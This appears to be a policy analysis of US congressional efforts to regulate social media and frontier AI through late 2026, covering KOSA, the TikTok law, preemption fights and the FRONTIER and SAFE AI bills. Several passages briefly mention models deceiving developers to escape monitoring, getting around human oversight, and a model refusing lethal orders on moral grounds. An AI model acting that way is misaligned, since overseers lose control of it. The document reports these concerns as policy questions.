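| Take It Down Act | 409–2, April 28, 2025 | Unanimous consent, February 13, 2025 | May 19, 2025 |
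| KOSA | No floor vote on the Senate's 2024 version; 267–117 for a package with a weaker version, June 29, 2026 | 91–3, July 30, 2024, in a package with a privacy bill | No |

FOSTA, the sex-trafficking exception to Section 230, came from a long Senate investigation of Backpage, a classified-ads site. In January 2017, a subcommittee reported that Backpage had edited ads in ways that hid signs of child trafficking. Courts had dismissed victims' lawsuits because of Section 230. FOSTA allowed some of these lawsuits, let states prosecute platforms for trafficking, and made it a federal crime to run a site to promote prostitution. Large internet companies first opposed the bill, but their trade association accepted it after the sponsors narrowed it to platforms that knowingly assisted trafficking. Trump signed it on the day of Zuckerberg's first House hearing.

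FOSTA, the 2018 law against online sex trafficking, passed by a wide margin, but its results were less impressive. Federal agents had already seized Backpage under older laws a few days before Trump signed the bill. The Government Accountability Office found in 2021 that prosecutors had charged the new federal crime only once in three years. Sex workers said the law had cost them websites they used to screen dangerous clients.

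The TikTok law required ByteDance, the app's Chinese owner, to sell TikTok's American business or lose access to US app stores and hosting services. The House first passed it in March 2024 by 352 to 65, just after Trump, who was about to become the Republican presidential nominee, announced his opposition. Experiments have found that voters often follow Trump's position, but 197 of the 212 House Republicans who voted supported the bill. House leaders then attached a revised version to a package that included aid for Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan, so the final votes are an imprecise measure of support for the TikTok provisions.

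The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, and Trump then postponed enforcing it for a year. In December 2025 TikTok confirmed a deal that valued its American business at about $14 billion. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that a group led by Oracle, Silver Lake and MGX was to hold 45 percent and ByteDance 19.9 percent, the most the law allowed. Techdirt, a blog that had opposed the law, wrote in July 2026 that Washington's concerns had "magically melted away" even though ByteDance kept a stake and people still used the same app. Large majorities in both parties had passed the law, but the president decided when to apply it and what counted as compliance.

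Cruz and Klobuchar sponsored the Take It Down Act, which made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, a rule the Federal Trade Commission enforces. Meta, Google, X and First Lady Melania Trump supported the bill. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, warned that people could use false complaints to get lawful posts removed. The law doesn't amend Section 230 or give victims a new right to sue. A separate bill would let them sue over sexual deepfakes. The Senate passed it in January 2026, but the House had not taken it up by mid-November, according to *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026).

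### The Kids Online Safety Act

The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) would impose a duty of care on platforms, legally requiring them to take reasonable steps in designing their products to prevent harms to minors such as eating disorders, depression and anxiety. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 in July 2024. A House committee then approved a changed version, but Speaker Mike Johnson never brought it to the floor.

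Part of the resistance came from the old dispute over speech. Some House Republicans feared that a Democratic administration would use the duty of care to suppress conservative views, for example on abortion. Some gay and transgender rights groups had feared that conservative officials would use it against material about sexuality and gender. A duty to prevent depression requires somebody to decide what makes teenagers depressed, so even a bill about design could lead to arguments about content. Still, only three senators opposed the bill, and it had not split the parties as Section 230 had.

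When the House took up KOSA again, the parties split over preemption. Republicans wanted one national standard, while many Democrats objected that it would override stronger state laws. In December 2025 a subcommittee approved a House version 13 to 10. In March 2026 the full Energy and Commerce Committee combined 12 bills, including a version of KOSA, into the KIDS Act and approved it on a party-line vote.

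By June the chair, Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, had made a deal with the senior Democrat, Frank Pallone of New Jersey. Under the deal, states could keep or pass stricter laws, and the bill gained privacy protections for minors. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reported that the House passed it on June 29 under a fast procedure that requires two-thirds of those voting. The bill needed 256 votes and got 267. The concession on preemption probably helped it go from a party-line bill to one with a two-thirds majority in about three months.

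The House bill required only "reasonable policies" against certain harms and left out the Senate bill's duty of care. Blumenthal had called the House bill "dead in the Senate" a week before the vote, according to MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026). Pallone answered critics by calling it "a floor, not the ceiling," because states could still impose a duty of care. By then both sides were bipartisan, as Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) noted, with Guthrie and Pallone on one side and Blackburn, Blumenthal and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, on the other.

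The White House had meanwhile tied KOSA to AI. Stan (2026) reported in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* on June 10 that the administration was negotiating to block state AI laws in exchange for KOSA, a bill against unauthorized AI copies of people, and federal age verification. Blackburn put KOSA into an AI package along these lines. She and Cruz met Trump on July 20 to discuss it, but he did not endorse it, according to Duball (2026) in *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*. The proposed trade could win votes from Republicans who wanted national AI rules, but it also gave opponents of preemption a reason to vote against a children's bill.

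On August 5 the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved KOSA (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). It was one of four child-safety measures the committee advanced that day, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. But Republicans continued to disagree among themselves about AI. On September 30 Cruz blocked Blackburn's bill to let people sue over AI deepfakes (Raw Story, 2026, *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*).

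KOSA had not become law by early December 2026. Any version that Congress has not passed by January 3, 2027, will expire, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

The STOP CSAM Act had a better chance of passing before then, because it was part of a proposed amendment to the Senate's annual defense bill. The amendment would let victims sue platforms that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly hosted child sexual abuse material, and Section 230 would not limit those lawsuits. The House's bill did not include it, and negotiators had not published a final text by December 5, according to *The STOP CSAM Act in US defence bill negotiations and end-to-end encryption* (2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation fears that companies would weaken encryption to avoid being sued over messages they can't read. Under the amendment, using encryption couldn't by itself make a company liable, but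 courts could still consider it as evidence.

### What the successful bills had in common

The three laws dealt with sex trafficking, a platform's Chinese owner and intimate images published without consent, so Republicans and Democrats didn't have to agree on how platforms should treat political opinions. This probably made the laws much easier to pass, but it can't be enough by itself. The STOP CSAM Act also deals with something that both parties condemn, and it has been pending since 2023.

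The biggest American platforms accepted FOSTA in its final form and supported the Take It Down Act. TikTok fought the law against it, but its American competitors stood to gain from a ban. A duty of care, or a new right for victims to sue, would expose many American companies to costs that are hard to predict. Industry resistance therefore fits the pattern of which bills became law about as well as disputes over speech do. Three laws are too few to tell which explanation is better, especially since the TikTok law passed as part of a foreign aid package.

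The parties came close to agreement on privacy. In July 2022 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a national privacy bill by 53 to 2. Nancy Pelosi, then the Democratic Speaker, declined to bring it to the floor in that form, objecting that it would override California's stronger protections. The parties' opposite complaints about moderation explain well why Section 230 has survived, but they explain the failure of KOSA less well and the failure of the privacy bill hardly at all.

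## Congress and AI since 2023

When Congress turned to AI in 2023, its members had social media in mind. On May 16 a Senate Judiciary subcommittee questioned Sam Altman, whose company OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than six months earlier. "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media," said Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's Democratic chair. He said it now had to act on AI before the risks became real.

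### Six Senate hearings

Courthouse News described a cooperative mood at the hearing. Josh Hawley wondered whether AI would be more like the printing press, which spread knowledge, or the atom bomb. Altman proposed a new federal agency that would license and test AI models. Dick Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full committee, praised the parties for working together but advised them to take their time. He said Congress was "not designed" for rapid change and that the Senate's purpose was "to slow things down."

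People drew different lessons from social media. Blumenthal thought Congress had acted too late. Aleksander Mądry, an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had warned a House committee that March against relying on technology companies, whose priorities differ from the government's. Three years later, the California Democrat Schiff (2026) combined the two complaints in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, writing that inaction had left the companies to regulate themselves. None of the three blamed fighting between the parties.

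The subcommittee held six hearings on the "Oversight of AI" in 2023 and 2024. Leach (2026) studied all six, about 15 hours of testimony, in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented, grouped short passages of testimony by theme, and looked for ideas about AI that industry witnesses raised and senators took up.

The appendix to Leach's study lists 21 witnesses, eight of whom (38 percent) Leach classified only as industry. The total rises to 11 (52 percent) with people who also had another role, such as a professorship, and to 13 (62 percent) with former industry employees. Leach writes that participants "overwhelmingly" represented the technology industry, and at one point counts ten industry representatives among only 16 participants. "Overwhelmingly" is too strong for the series as a whole, but it better fits the first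 three hearings, which dealt with general rules for AI. Seven of their nine witnesses had an industry label, including executives from OpenAI, IBM, Anthropic, Nvidia and Microsoft. The hearing on journalism had no technology witnesses.

The label is also a poor guide to a witness's opinions. Leach classified Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, as both academic and industry, but Bengio had signed a public letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

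Leach found three ideas that industry and senators shared. The first was that AI would bring enormous benefits. Altman said that OpenAI's tools might one day help to cure cancer but could not do so yet. When Blumenthal later listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses," he left out that qualification. The second was that nobody could stop AI. An Nvidia executive said the genie was out of the bottle, and Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, used the same image. The third, which Leach calls AI nationalism, was that American companies were building AI on American values and had to stay ahead of China. In Leach's view, these ideas made the present harms of AI seem minor and strict rules seem impossible or foreign.

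Every senator the study quotes is a Democrat, so the study is good evidence that Democrats repeated the industry's ideas but weaker evidence that Republicans did. Republican leaders have since used the third idea, as when Speaker Mike Johnson warned in March 2026 that the window for American leadership in AI would not stay open forever. Leach also chose representative quotations and did not count how often each idea came up, so another reader might have found different themes.

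The shared ideas seem to have ruled out some policies more than others. Senators who believed AI was inevitable still wanted to regulate it. Blumenthal dismissed a pause in development, saying, "I don't think it's going to happen," but he and Hawley later wrote a bill that would require developers to submit their models for government evaluation.

### The Senate forums and the House task force

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, thought ordinary hearings were too slow for AI. He and another Democrat, Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, joined two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana, to host nine private "AI Insight Forums" between September and December 2023. Sam Altman, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk attended the first one, along with labor leaders, civil rights advocates and researchers. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts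 Democrat, objected to letting technology billionaires advise senators behind closed doors.

In May 2024 the four senators who had hosted the Senate's AI forums published a plan that called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on nonmilitary AI research but left most decisions about regulation to the committees. Agreeing to fund research was easier than agreeing on what companies must do, because funding required no concessions from the participants.

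The House took a more formal approach in February 2024, when Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, appointed a task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats, led by Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, both from California. Its report, published that December, had 66 findings and 89 recommendations. It favored letting existing agencies regulate AI in their own fields and adding new laws gradually. It discussed the advantages and drawbacks of preempting state laws but recommended only further study.

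The task force had equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats, so its report could include only what both parties would accept. That made its findings more credible to both sides, but the task force could not send a bill to the floor, and its caution about preempting state laws was not binding. Five months after the report, House Republicans voted to block state AI laws for ten years.

### What the 99 to 1 vote decided

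The ten-year moratorium was part of a large tax and spending bill that the House passed on May 22, 2025, by 215 to 214, with no Democratic votes. The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing most laws regulating AI models and automated decisions. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, later admitted that she had not known the moratorium was in the bill when she voted for it.

Putting the moratorium on state AI laws in a budget package avoided a filibuster, but the rules for such packages exclude a plain ban because it doesn't affect the budget. Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore made the moratorium a condition for receiving some federal broadband money. States could keep their AI laws if they gave up the money.

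Some Republicans still objected. Marsha Blackburn wanted to protect a Tennessee law that bans unauthorized AI copies of musicians' voices. On June 29 Blackburn and Cruz agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt laws on children's safety and on people's voices and likenesses. But the exemption would not cover a law that put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Critics said a court could read this as canceling the exemption, since almost any rule burdens the company it applies to.

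Blackburn withdrew from the deal a day later, saying that it could still let technology companies exploit children, musicians and conservatives. She and Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, offered an amendment to remove the moratorium, which the Senate passed 99 to 1 early on July 1. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against it.

The margin greatly overstates how far senators agreed. Even Cruz, who had written the provision, voted to remove it. With 47 Democrats opposed, four Republicans were enough to defeat the moratorium. Once its supporters knew they had lost, they had no reason to publicly support something unpopular. A vote on the five-year version while Blackburn still supported it would have been a much better measure of senators' views.

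Senators were also voting on this particular moratorium, not on preemption in general. The package offered no federal safety rules in return for the state laws it would block, so a senator who wanted national standards had good reason to vote against it. Some people in the industry agreed. According to Biometric Update, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called a ten-year ban "too blunt" and wanted Congress to make developers disclose how they test their models. Cruz kept arguing against a "patchwork" of state laws. Republican leaders tried and failed to put preemption into the annual defense bill that autumn, before Trump issued his order against state AI laws.

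### The White House framework

In March 2026 the White House published a set of ideas for a federal AI law. Its four subjects were protecting children, protecting creators, preventing censorship, and letting communities make their own decisions about data centers. Frontier safety was not among them. The law would also have overridden most state regulation of AI.

Rep. Ted Lieu's *Tech* (2026), a news analysis on his website, lists what Democrats found missing, including worker protections, privacy, transparency, a way for consumers to seek compensation, and a serious role for the states. Democrats also expected to raise civil rights and energy. Each addition would have brought in another group of supporters but also reopened an old argument between the parties.

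Timing was another obstacle to a deal. Lieu, a member of the House Democratic leadership who was helping to write the party's own framework, thought Democrats should wait until 2027 if they expected to win the House, because they would then have more leverage. The same prospect gave Republicans a reason to make concessions in 2026, while they could still control the outcome. They did not concede enough for a deal, and the Democrats' position is now much stronger. But waiting left frontier developers without federal safety duties for at least another year.

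### A bipartisan House bill

On June 4 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft of a more detailed proposal, the Great American AI Act. Sponsors circulate discussion drafts for comment before introducing a bill. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), two more Republicans, Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana, and two more Democrats, Scott Peters of California and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, joined them.

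The draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. They would have had to report serious incidents to CAISI within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone was in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Every six months, a federally licensed independent organization would have checked whether each large developer was following the rules and taking adequate precautions. Fines could have reached $1 million a day.

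In return, the draft would have blocked, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of an AI model. States could still have regulated how companies offer and use AI. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that this boundary is hard to draw. A rule about how companies offer chatbots to the public would probably have survived, but a rule that forced a company to change how it trains the model might not have.

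The draft would have most affected the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as laws on transparency, safety plans and incident reporting. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" them, but developers would no longer have had to obey the state versions.

Whether that would have weakened the rules depends on the provision:

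- The federal deadline for most incident reports matched California's 15 days, but New York and Illinois allow only 72 hours.
- New York and Illinois can fine repeat offenders up to $3 million, three times the federal maximum for a single violation.
- The federal definition of an incident did not require anyone to have suffered harm, which made it broader than the state definitions. But unlike them, it left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring.
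- The federal system of licensed auditors went further than anything in the three state laws.

For people worried about loss of control, the most serious of these differences is the omission of deceptive models. A developer's safety plan would still have had to address models that get around human oversight, but the developer might not have had to report an incident in which a model did so by deception.

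AI safety advocates were among the draft's strongest critics. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn minimum protections into a maximum. The group had already run ads in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose limits on state laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risks but argued that a national standard should protect people at least as much as the state laws it replaces.

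Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the draft bill within hours, even though three of its six sponsors were Democrats. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called it the best chance yet for significant federal action, but said industry, labor and civil society groups opposed it. Bipartisan sponsorship protected the draft from attack by the other party, but the sponsors' usual allies still attacked it.

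### The FRONTIER Act

The same six members introduced a shorter bill in July, the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House sent it to committee on July 23. The sponsors dropped the sections on workers and education to focus on frontier models. They also narrowed the preemption, so the bill would block only certain kinds of state safety rules instead of all state laws on model development.

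The FRONTIER Act would place heavier duties on larger developers. In a summary of the bill, Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Anyone who trained one would have to publish information about it and report incidents. Developers that had spent heavily on AI over the previous three years would also need safety plans and outside audits. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Franklin as saying that the bill covers only a "handful of companies."

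This size limit matters for Republican support because the FRONTIER Act would apply to very few businesses, unlike the Illinois and Colorado measures that drew Republican opposition in 2021.

Some critics of the June draft viewed the new bill more favorably. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, a policy director at AVERI, an institute that promotes outside audits of AI, who had been concerned about the draft, called the new bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far. Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, to the preemption and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. Scott Peters saw the narrower bill as proof that publishing a draft had worked. In a release from Rep. Jay Obernolte, he said uniform standards were better than a "fifty-state" patchwork.

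By mid-September the House had not voted on it. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor either. Committees had approved them, but the House's Republican leaders, who decide what the chamber votes on, did not bring them up.

### Two efforts in the Senate

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would create a program in the Energy Department to evaluate the most advanced AI systems. Developers could not release such a system without taking part, though the bill sets no minimum score. The bill would leave state laws in place.

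A year later, employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned that AI could threaten human survival, and AI agents had recently hacked real websites. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders to ask for a vote, arguing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough." Other members revived their own proposals. Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, promoted a bill requiring companies to build a human-controlled "kill switch" into their systems.

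Solender compares this with earlier crises, which have often brought the parties together. In 2021 and 2022, after the attack on the Capitol and during the pandemic, Congress passed bipartisan laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns. But a warning about a future disaster puts less pressure on Congress than a disaster that has already happened. Johnson indicated that the House would not act on AI before leaving for a six-week recess and said Congress should not "smother American innovation." Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax.

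Johnson had said in March that inaction on AI was "unacceptable." The two statements are easier to reconcile if his main concern was the state laws. The White House framework would have removed many of them, while most of the September proposals would have added federal duties.

The Senate Commerce Committee seemed more likely to produce a bill. Cruz was negotiating with Amy Klobuchar. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. Their draft would also have overridden state AI laws. The power to block models was a major concession for Cruz, who usually argues against burdens on AI companies, and overriding state laws was an equally large one for a Democrat.

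Cantwell publicly raised objections on September 9. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) describes a dispute over how far the bill should go. By the end of the month the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold that without an agreement, the committee could not take up the bill until after the election, adding, "I'm frustrated by that" (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). On October 7 Cantwell published separate principles that included a federal role in testing AI (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

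Klobuchar and Cantwell are both Democrats who want federal AI safety rules. Their disagreement mattered because Cantwell was the committee's senior Democrat, and Democratic senators would have looked to both for guidance before voting for a deal with Cruz. A senator negotiating with the other party can rarely promise many votes without the support of their own party's committee leader.

Companies were also writing proposals. In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. Even supporters of regulation disagree about how strict it should be.

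### Proposals after the midterms

After Democrats won both chambers in November, lawmakers became more ambitious. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that were under consideration by December 4. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would preempt stronger state laws.

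Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. It relies on independent organizations to evaluate models. Obernolte is not a sponsor of this version, though Trahan says they are still talking.

Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model, similar to the licensing Altman suggested in 2023. Like Trahan's bill, it would leave the testing to independent organizations. According to Targeted News Service, Schiff announced it on December 3 without a Republican sponsor.

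The SAFE AI Act is the strictest. Its sponsors are two Democrats, Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, and one Republican, Celeste Maloy of Utah. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and developers would be liable if their models took unintended actions that harmed others. CAISI could also set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and require human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues think this would let it ban fully automated AI development.

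Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for state rules. Maloy defends it in more conservative terms, describing clear rules with an outside check that leave room "for Utah and other states" to add their own. Republicans have long argued for preserving state power, and here that argument supports stricter regulation.

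The bill has two practical problems. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. If Trump signed it in June 2027, they would begin in December 2028, a month before he leaves office, and frontier models would probably be far more capable by then. Emergency powers to halt dangerous models would take effect almost immediately, but the Commerce secretary, Trump's own appointee, would decide when to use them. House Democrats, who plan to investigate the department, would be giving new powers to an official they don't trust.

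The table lists the main federal proposals, with their status on December 5, 2026.

| Proposal | Sponsors or negotiators | Main duty | State laws | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Developers submit advanced systems for federal evaluation | Stay in force | Introduced; sponsors asked for a vote in September 2026 |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Trump administration (R) | Protections for children, creators, speech and communities | Mostly overridden | A set of ideas, not a bill |
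| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Obernolte, Franklin, Houchin (R); Trahan, Peters, Subramanyam (D) | Safety plans, incident reports and audits every six months | No laws on model development for three years | Replaced by the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | The same six | Similar duties that grow with a developer's size | A narrower set overridden | Sent to committee |
| Senate Commerce talks, 2026 | Cruz (R), Klobuchar (D) | Duty of care; government may block unsafe models | Overridden | Stalled in September |
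| Revised FRONTIER Act, autumn 2026 | Trahan (D) | Independent evaluation; government may block dangerous models | Stronger ones stay in force | Proposed |
| MONITOR Act, December 2026 | Schiff (D) | Approval before release | Stronger ones stay in force | Announced December 3 |
| SAFE AI Act, December 2026 | Jacobs, Beyer (D); Maloy (R) | Government testing inside companies; binding safety standards | Stronger ones stay in force | Discussion draft |

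None of these is law, and the bills among them will expire, like KOSA, when the new Congress begins. In June, the law firm Steptoe (2026) reviewed selected federal AI bills and listed only one as enacted, the Take It Down Act, the law on intimate images.

### A new caucus and the Nvidia hearings

George Whitesides, a California Democrat, is founding the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with Beyer and Moran. A caucus is a voluntary group of members that can share information and recruit sponsors but cannot issue subpoenas or approve bills. According to Newsweek, this would be the first caucus in Congress to focus on the safety and security risks of advanced AI. Its founders also want to keep the United States competitive, and Whitesides rejects the idea that the only choices are doing nothing and banning AI.

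The founders could still disagree about almost all the proposals in the table, which fall between doing nothing and a ban. They may find it easier to agree on gathering information. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a bill described by Rep. George Whitesides, would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems can do AI research by themselves. It responds to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to help develop ways to control the pace of automated AI development.

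Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican who is leaving Congress, doubts that any of this will lead to effective rules. He argues that technology executives write the laws meant to regulate them and then fund the politicians who pass them. The circulation of Anthropic's draft gives this complaint some support, although the bills introduced in the following weeks were much stricter than the company's text.

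Oversight of Nvidia has been more bipartisan than efforts to pass a safety law. In the first week of December, committees in both chambers questioned its chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips that reached China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang denied knowing about this. Hashim and colleagues reported that members of both parties were hostile. Brian Mast, a Florida Republican, accused Huang of "very willful blindness." Further hearings are scheduled for this month, before Democrats take control.

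The parties had less to settle in the Nvidia case than they do on frontier safety, where they must first agree on what the rules should be. Congress and earlier presidents had already restricted exports of advanced chips to China, so members were asking whether a company had evaded those restrictions.

### Disputes between the parties and within them

Preemption comes closest to a party dispute. Trump, Cruz and House Republican leaders want national rules to replace state ones, and most Democrats want the states to remain free to go further. But among Republicans, Blackburn ended the 2025 compromise, Maloy wants to protect Utah's powers, and Hawley's bill would leave state laws in place. Among Democrats, Trahan, Peters and Subramanyam were willing to give up some state laws in exchange for federal standards, and Klobuchar was negotiating a similar trade.

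The sponsorship of the FRONTIER Act suggests how important that trade was to Republicans. The July bill included preemption and had three Republican sponsors. The revised version leaves stronger state laws in force and has no Republican sponsors so far. Other changes, such as the wider power to block models, may have put the three sponsors off, and some of them may return. Democrats won the midterms between the two versions, so Trahan had less need to offer preemption.

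Each party is divided over how strict the federal rules should be. Cantwell and Klobuchar could not agree, and neither Schiff's licensing system nor Trahan's lighter approach has become the Democratic position. Among Republicans, Hawley wants mandatory evaluations, while Johnson worries about stifling innovation. The strictest of the December proposals is the only one with a Republican sponsor, Maloy, which is some evidence against the theory that Republicans will accept only mild measures. However, Maloy is just one member, and three Republicans had sponsored the milder July bill.

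The parties differ more clearly on what else an AI law should cover. Democrats asked the White House for labor and civil rights protections, while the administration wanted provisions against censorship. Obernolte and Trahan avoided much of this dispute by removing workforce provisions from their July bill. That made the bill easier to defend as a safety measure but gave labor groups less reason to support it.

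Lawmakers also disagree about timing. Lieu wanted Democrats to wait for more leverage, which they now have in Congress but not in the White House. Trahan argued in December that Democrats should deliver AI rules before the 2028 election. Moran urged fellow Republicans to answer voters' worries with safeguards that still let the industry move quickly. Trahan and Moran both want something to show voters by the election, so each has a reason to bargain with the other party.

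## How far the social media comparison holds

Members of Congress have compared AI with social media since their first hearing on ChatGPT, usually to argue that Congress should act sooner this time. The comparison helps only if AI is hard to regulate for the same reasons social media was.

| Point of comparison | Social media | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| What the main bills regulate | Largely what platforms show, recommend or remove | Largely what models can do, and what developers must test and report |
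| The parties' complaints | Opposite on moderation, similar on children | Similar on dangerous capabilities, opposed on some other questions |
| First prominent hearing | April 2018, 14 years after Facebook began | May 2023, less than six months after ChatGPT came out |
| Constitutional limits | The First Amendment protects many moderation decisions | Probably weaker for safety tests, unsettled for chatbots' answers |
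| Industry's stance | Accepted narrow laws, resisted broad liability | Leading developers ask for rules, but the industry funds both sides |
| National security | Decisive for the TikTok law | Part of nearly every debate |
| Laws passed since that hearing | At least four in 8.7 years | One in 3.6 years, and none on frontier safety |

### What the parties are arguing about

On content moderation, the parties have little room for compromise because each party's remedy would worsen the problem the other complains about. Most frontier AI bills concern what a model can do, such as break into a computer network, and whether its developer has tested for it. Neither party wants models to be better at helping attackers, so the parties can compromise on testing.

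Even the fight over state AI laws was partly about how long to block them and which ones to block. *US House Subcommittee Hosts Hearing* (Hendrix, 2025) contains the transcript of a hearing held the day before the House voted for the ten-year moratorium. Jay Obernolte defended the moratorium but said he would "love to see this be months, not years." Lori Trahan attacked it as a giveaway to the technology industry but agreed that a patchwork of state laws was bad for business and consumers. A year later they settled on three years, for a narrower set of laws.

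Military AI may divide members more sharply. *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use* (2026), from Senator Slotkin's office, describes a bill to stop the Defense Department from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorization. According to an account on Representative Min's office website, the Virginia Republican John McGuire worried at a House roundtable that a model might block lethal action by American forces on "moral" grounds. A law could satisfy both lawmakers by requiring a human to give the order and the model to follow it, but they would ask a developer for very different assurances.

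### Early hearings, few laws

Congress paid attention to AI much earlier than it did to social media. Facebook already had more than two billion users when Mark Zuckerberg first testified. Early attention has not yet produced more laws, though. Congress has passed a social media law about every two years since 2018, and only the Take It Down Act on AI since 2023. (That act covers both real images and AI fakes, so the table counts it twice.)

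These rates depend on when the count starts. Ambrose (2023) mentions the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which coordinates federal AI research and passed before most people had heard of chatbots. FOSTA, the 2018 sex-trafficking law, came out of an investigation that began long before Zuckerberg's hearings. It is fairer to compare the two subjects after the same amount of attention. By November 2021, three years and seven months after Zuckerberg first testified, FOSTA was the only social media law Congress had passed. AI has now had about as much attention, and Congress has also passed one law on it. The next social media laws didn't come until 2024, and a similar gap would matter more for frontier AI because the models change quickly.

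### Courts, companies and China

A law requiring AI companies to test whether a model can hack a power grid regulates a product's abilities rather than an opinion, so it should be easier to defend in court than a rule about social media posts. Disclosure rules are harder to defend. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled against parts of a California law that made platforms report how they moderated hate speech and misinformation, because the state was probably forcing them to speak. An AI company could try the same argument against a law requiring it to publish a safety plan, although a plan for preventing cyberattacks is less political than a report on moderating hate speech.

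Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, thinks the AI industry's stance settles whether the government should act, since industries "do not typically lobby for their own regulation." But Zuckerberg called for new internet rules in a 2019 newspaper article, and Facebook later ran ads asking Congress to update them, though it did not support every bill that followed. AI executives go further than Zuckerberg did when they warn that their own products could cause a catastrophe. But the weak bill that Anthropic circulated is a reason to doubt that they will accept a law that burdens them.

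National security helped the TikTok law pass because restricting the company meant resisting China. The leading AI developers are American, so many Republicans think restricting them would help China. Gus Bilirakis, the Florida Republican who chaired the May 2025 hearing, warned that heavy-handed rules could make the country lose its lead. Security arguments work better for narrow measures. The ATOMIC Act, a bipartisan bill described by Representative Sara Jacobs's office (2026), would have the Energy Department test AI models for nuclear risks for seven years. It would cover only developers that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years.

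### Whether Congress waited too long

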